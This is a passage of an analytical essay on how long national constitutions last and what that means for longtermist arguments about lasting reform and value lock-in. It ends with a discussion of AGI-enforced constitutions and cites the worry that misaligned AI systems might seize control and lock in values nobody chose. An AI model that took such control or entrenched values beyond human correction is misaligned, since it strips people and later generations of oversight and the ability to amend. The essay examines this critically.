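Ginsburg and Melton, two of the book's three authors, later questioned how much amending rules matter. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), they found that a country's "amendment culture," or shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable, predicts constitutional change better than its amending rule does. They had no surveys of these attitudes, so they used the rate at which the country had amended its previous constitution as a proxy, and entered zero for a country's first constitution.

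This weakens the 2007 result. If amending rules have no predictable effect on how often countries amend, a measure of how easy it is to amend a constitution based on those rules may reflect something else about the countries that chose them. But Ginsburg and Melton thought that procedure and culture probably both influence flexibility.

The Greek constitutional scholars Xenophon Contiades and Alkmene Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, welcomed the attention to culture but argued that counting past amendments cannot measure it. They used the example of Greece, where an amendment requires votes in two successive parliaments with a general election between them. Ginsburg and Melton suggested that such a delay gives public opinion time to change. According to Contiades and Fotiadou, Greek voters seldom think about amendments at general elections, and the main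 obstacle is distrust between the parties.

A country's past amendment rate is also an imperfect measure of its amendment culture, because countries often keep their amending procedure when they replace a constitution. A high past rate may therefore be due to an easy rule instead of a permissive culture. Tarabar and Young (2021), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, measured culture separately, using survey-based scores of national values for up to 128 constitutional episodes in 54 countries. Countries that were more individualistic or more comfortable with uncertainty amended their constitutions more often. With these scores in the model, the amendment rate of the previous constitution was no longer a significant predictor.

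George Tsebelis (2025), in *Time Inconsistency and Other Correlates of Constitutional Length*, argues that amendment rules do matter. He finds that democracies amend less often when more bodies have to agree and when each needs a larger majority. Ginsburg and Melton also included authoritarian states, where a ruler who controls every body that must agree can meet even a strict requirement. That may explain part of the disagreement. Rules probably do affect amendment in democracies, but they may not explain the whole gap between 70 and 13 percent.

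### Do longer constitutions last longer?

Elkins and colleagues expected in 2007 that long constitutions would end sooner, because detailed commitments leave an executive less room to act. Earlier research on American states had also found that shorter constitutions were more durable. Their data showed the reverse, with a ratio of 0.26 between the shortest and the longest texts. In the paper's conclusion, Elkins and colleagues still named only two qualities of durable constitutions, an open adoption process and flexibility. They added specificity as a third in the abstract of another version, and they give the reasons for it in the book.

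Revising a theory in light of evidence is reasonable, but the result that prompted the revision cannot also confirm it. The book's larger dataset is not an independent test either, because it covers mostly the same constitutions.

The number of words is also a rough measure of specificity. Contiades and Fotiadou cite the empirical legal scholars Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin, who criticized Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton for not translating specificity into a precise indicator. The 2007 figure for India, 115,325 words, includes amendments up to 2002. If other texts were counted in the same way, some constitutions may be long because they have lasted.

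Tsebelis sees a long constitutional text as a defect. He calculates how often each democracy would amend its constitution if only its amendment rules mattered, and subtracts this from the actual rate. The difference tends to be larger for longer constitutions, which suggests that they contain more provisions that later generations feel they must change. But the relationship is weak, with length accounting for 8 percent of the variation across 100 democracies. He also associates long constitutions with lower income per person and more corruption.

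His findings concern the amendment of constitutions, not their replacement. A long constitution could need frequent amendment and still outlast a short one, provided politicians can agree on the changes.

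## What does the figure show about lasting reform and value lock-in?

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Its supporters need to know whether changes people make today will still matter in several centuries. Constitutions are an obvious test, because they are usually meant to last and are usually harder to change than other laws. If half of them are gone within 18 or 19 years, other reforms may seem unlikely to last for centuries.

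### MacAskill's three factors

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill assesses a change by its significance, persistence and contingency. Significance is the average value that the new state of affairs adds while it lasts. Persistence is how long it lasts, and contingency is how far it depended on the action and would not have come about anyway. Multiplying the three gives the value of the action. If a state of affairs lasts *T* years with the action and would have lasted *T*₀ years without it, then:

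value of the action = significance × *T* × (*T* − *T*₀)/*T*

Contingency is the fraction of a reform's lifetime during which the country would otherwise have gone without it. Suppose a constitution secures free elections for 60 years, but the country would otherwise have introduced them ten years later and kept them until the same date. The contingency is one sixth, and the drafters can take credit for ten years of free elections. Now suppose another constitution secures them for only 18 years, in a country that would otherwise have had none. Its drafters can take credit for all 18 years, so the shorter-lived constitution did more good.

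A survival curve for constitutions measures only persistence. Persistence and contingency may even be negatively correlated, because a popular provision is likely to last and also likely to have been adopted anyway. MacAskill warns in the *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future that, under uncertainty, multiplying the expected values of significance, persistence and contingency does not give the expected value of their product.

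MacAskill uses the American constitution to illustrate a pattern he calls "early plasticity, later rigidity", in which an institution is easy to shape at first and then becomes hard to change. The drafters wrote the document in 116 days, and eleven amendments followed within about six years. Since 1971 there has been only one, which MacAskill calls something of a fluke. Madison proposed it in 1789, but too few states ratified it, and a Texas student, Gregory Watson, revived it in the 1980s.

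MacAskill's notes on this example cite a history of the drafting and a list of amendments. The *End Notes* don't cite Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton or any estimate of how long constitutions last. The book's point about rigidity therefore rests on one unusual country. Richard Albert (2021), a scholar of constitutional change, lists endurance among three features that set the American constitution apart. Most constitutions don't last long enough to become rigid in the way the American one has.

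Age alone does not explain the American case either. In *The Philosophy of Amendment*, the historian Jill Lepore (2024) agrees that the document has been effectively unamendable since 1971, but she puts much of the blame on political polarization and the rise of originalism, the doctrine that a constitution means what it meant when it was adopted. Although it took a war to get them, the three amendments that followed the Civil War show that the constitution could still change more than 70 years after the founding. They ended slavery and later allowed courts to apply much of the Bill of Rights to the states.

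Rigidity is also different from persistence. In the 2007 estimates, constitutions that were hard to amend tended to end sooner.

### Would a world government's constitution last?

In their paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves made the much stronger claim that if people create a world government, the values in its constitution will "constrain future decision-makers indefinitely".

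If "constitution" means a written document, the history of national constitutions gives little support to this claim. Later governments could amend, replace or ignore the document. Even if they kept it, other things might matter more, such as who held power at the start, what the population wanted, and how courts read the text.

A world government would avoid two of the risks in the 2007 model, defeat in war and the influence of neighbours' new constitutions. But it could still suffer a coup or slide into authoritarian rule, and it would have to hold together a more diverse population than any existing state. Greaves and MacAskill's claim is more plausible if "constitution" means the whole founding settlement, including who gets power and how they keep it, but data on written constitutions cannot confirm or refute that version of the claim.

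### Do reforms disappear with the constitution?

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes a common objection to trying to improve the long-term future, which is that the effects of almost everything people do will "wash out" over time, with human extinction as the main exception. The short lifespan of constitutions seems to support this objection. If documents that countries deliberately protect against change usually don't last long, less protected reforms should be even shorter-lived.

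This inference assumes that a constitution's provisions end when the constitution does. But the 0.53 correlation between successive constitutions suggests that many provisions outlive the document that contained them. Some of that overlap comes from features that most constitutions share, such as a legislature and a list of rights, which a country might have adopted without the older text. The correlation is therefore better evidence that provisions persist than that they depended on the earlier constitution.

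Ordinary laws can also survive a change of constitution. France's Civil Code of 1804, though much amended, has outlasted every French constitution before the present one. And a constitution can outlast an institution that its original text protected, as the American constitution outlasted slavery.

Values are harder to trace than laws, and there is no good measure of how long they last to compare with the lifespan of constitutions. An early draft of MacAskill's book discussed striking findings about the long-term harm done by slavery. They came from persistence studies, which link present-day differences between societies to events centuries ago. After critics attacked the methods of this research, he commissioned a review of some key papers and left the findings out because he was no longer confident in them. He does cite survey evidence that countries with a Confucian heritage still resemble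 one another, but calls it suggestive rather than conclusive.

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff came closer to measuring what longtermists want to know. In *Persistence in Policy*, he traced more than 800 policies that American states had put to close referendums since 1900, and compared those that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed. Chance plays a large part in such close results, so the two groups should otherwise be similar, and later differences between them are probably effects of the vote. Passing a referendum raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. Freitas-Groff attributes this to the public no longer paying attention after the vote, so that few people reopen the question.

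This design measures persistence and contingency together. Suppose 80 percent of the winning policies and 40 percent of the losing ones are in force a century later. A survival study would show that 80 percent of adopted policies had lasted, but the vote accounts for only 40 percentage points of that. The measured effect is still large, and it is strong evidence against the idea that political choices generally stop mattering within a few decades.

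The referendum evidence does not show that new constitutions have equally lasting effects, because the referendums mostly concerned narrower policies, in states whose national constitution stayed in force throughout. A president has more reason to try to remove a term limit than a rule that voters have forgotten. The estimate for 100 years also depends on the oldest referendums, and nobody can yet run the same test over 500 years.

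Some effects of a policy outlast the policy. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, point out that most of the carbon dioxide people emit today will leave the atmosphere within 200 years, but 20 to 35 percent can remain for thousands of years longer. A law that cuts emissions for 18 years before a new government repeals it can therefore affect the climate thousands of years later, unless emissions rise afterwards to make up the difference.

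This matters for proposals to make governments take more account of future people. *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), by Tyler John and MacAskill, suggests measures such as citizens' assemblies that speak for future generations and a legislative chamber that represents them. If a country wrote such a body into a typical new constitution, there would be about an even chance that its supporters would have to win support for it again within about 18 years. That is a serious weakness if the body needs centuries to do its work, but much less of one if it helps prevent an irreversible disaster in its first decade.

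### From 18 years to 1,000

Longtermists often discuss periods far longer than any written constitution has existed. Estimating the chance that a constitution lasts that long requires extending the survival curve, and the result depends almost entirely on how its risk of ending changes at ages nobody has observed.

The 2007 median of 18 years gives a simple formula for the share of constitutions still alive at age *t*:

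share alive = 0.5^((*t*/18)^*p*)

This is the Weibull model again, in which a *p* of 1 means a constant risk and a lower *p* means a declining one. The 2007 paper gives two figures for survival to age 50, 19 percent and 25 percent. Fitting the curve to them gives a *p* of 0.855 and 0.678 respectively. The last row of the table is instead based on the assumption that 1 percent of constitutions never die and the rest face a constant risk.

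| Assumption | Alive at 50 | Alive at 100 | Alive at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 15% | 2% | 2 in 10¹⁷ |
| Declining risk, 19% alive at 50 | 19% | 5% | 4.5 in 10 billion |
| Declining risk, 25% alive at 50 | 25% | 11% | 3 in 100,000 |
| Constant risk, but 1% never die | 15% | 3% | 1% |

The estimates differ by a factor of about five at 100 years, but at 1,000 years the highest is more than 100 trillion times the lowest. Ginsburg and Melton's count of century-old constitutions implies that roughly 6 percent survive that long. This is evidence against a constant risk, but it doesn't show what happens at 1,000 years.

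The survival rates in the first and last rows differ by less than half a percentage point at age 50, which is far too little to detect in a census of 792 constitutions. Yet one assumption makes survival to age 1,000 practically impossible, while one constitution in a hundred survives that long under the other. The data give no sign that immortal constitutions exist, but they cannot rule out a small number of them. The median of 18 or 19 years is good evidence about a new constitution's next few decades, but very weak evidence about its next few thousand years.

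### Could AI enforce a constitution permanently?

MacAskill replies to the washing-out objection that the causes of past change may not continue. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball in one slot. In the Forethought essay he argues that people have never been able to lock in the future because they die, cannot choose their successors' values, and cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. New technology, natural disasters, rebellion and foreign rivals have also upset their plans.

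MacAskill thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove most of these obstacles. A dominant power could give an AGI the goal of upholding a constitution and the means to enforce it. The power could keep copies of the AGI in many places, and consult the original version to check that later ones still had the same goal. He compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

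The argument draws on *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that, once AGI exists:

- people could store detailed values and goals for very long periods without losing information;
- with enough investment, they could build institutions of AI systems that pursue those goals faithfully;
- if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the power to defend itself, it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

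This could produce value lock-in, an event after which one set of values, or a narrow range of them, persists for an extremely long time. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such institutions are feasible, and they accept that hardly anyone may want to create one that its founders could not later change. In 2022 MacAskill put the chance of value lock-in at more than 10 percent this century and, if civilization survives long enough, at more than 80 percent eventually. These are personal judgments, and he did not derive them from data on past institutions.

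Supporters and sceptics disagree about the reference class, the group of past cases that should guide a forecast. A sceptic would put an AGI-enforced constitution among the hundreds of written constitutions that people expected to last but that did not. MacAskill would say that it differs from those constitutions because they had no AGI to enforce them.

Elkins and colleagues' theory gives MacAskill some support. People may fail to defend a constitution because nobody wants to resist alone, but an AGI that controlled the police and the army would not have this problem. If it worked as its designers intended, we could infer little about it from the death rate of constitutions that depend on human resistance.

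But the AGI would have to be in place first. On the 2007 curve, about a third of constitutions last less than ten years. If the enforcement system took a decade to build, the founding document would face roughly the usual risks during that time, and perhaps greater ones, since rivals would know this was their last chance to stop the system.

MacAskill suggests that rulers could get through this period in stages. A government secure for 10 years could use that time to secure itself for the next 20, then for the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the chance of failure is 10 percent at every stage. Seven stages cover more than 1,000 years, and the chance of surviving all of them is 48 percent. Seventeen stages cover more than a million years, and the chance falls to 17 percent.

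These odds are much better than those in the table because the yearly risk halves each time the length of a stage doubles. Constitutions have never become safer nearly this quickly. On the fitted curves, a constitution's yearly risk halves only when its age increases about ninefold, or even 120-fold. The argument therefore works only if AGI changes how risk falls with age, which has no historical precedent.

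It also depends on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had solved this problem, though they expected that people could with enough time and effort. They added that failure would probably not return the world to its usual pattern of change, because misaligned AI systems might take control and lock in values that no one had chosen.

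Amendment poses a harder problem for the constitution itself. If the AGI allows amendments, later generations can gradually replace the founders' values, even though the document may survive. If the AGI forbids them, it gives up the flexibility that seems to have helped constitutions last, and must rely on force when circumstances change. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme version in which the institution stops philosophical and even technological progress to avoid questions it cannot answer from its original values. They note that this could backfire, for example by leaving the institution unable to escape Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

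MacAskill cites centuries of purges and religious persecution as evidence that people would try to lock in their values. These examples are weaker evidence that people could succeed, because purges have often been better at destroying a rival's values than at preserving those of the people who ordered them. The crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in medieval France, helped wipe them out, but Hitler's regime lasted 12 years and Pol Pot's less than four.

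MacAskill's most hopeful example is again the American constitution. He suggests that if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AGI-enforced institutions on liberal principles, the founders will have steered the very long-term future in a direction they would have preferred. In that case, the constitution's survival to the present would matter far more than its expected lifespan under ordinary conditions. But the people who built those institutions would choose which of the founders' values to keep, so they would deserve much of the credit or blame.

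Whether such permanence would be good is a separate question. Jefferson thought one generation had no right to bind the next for more than 19 years, and an AGI-enforced constitution could bind all later generations. Finnveden and colleagues warn that a stable institution with badly chosen values could be a catastrophe, but also that liberal democracy may need some kind of stability to survive. The philosopher Toby Ord, as MacAskill reports in his *End Notes*, suggests that humanity should perhaps commit permanently to avoiding extinction and other terrible outcomes, and for now try to lock in nothing more.
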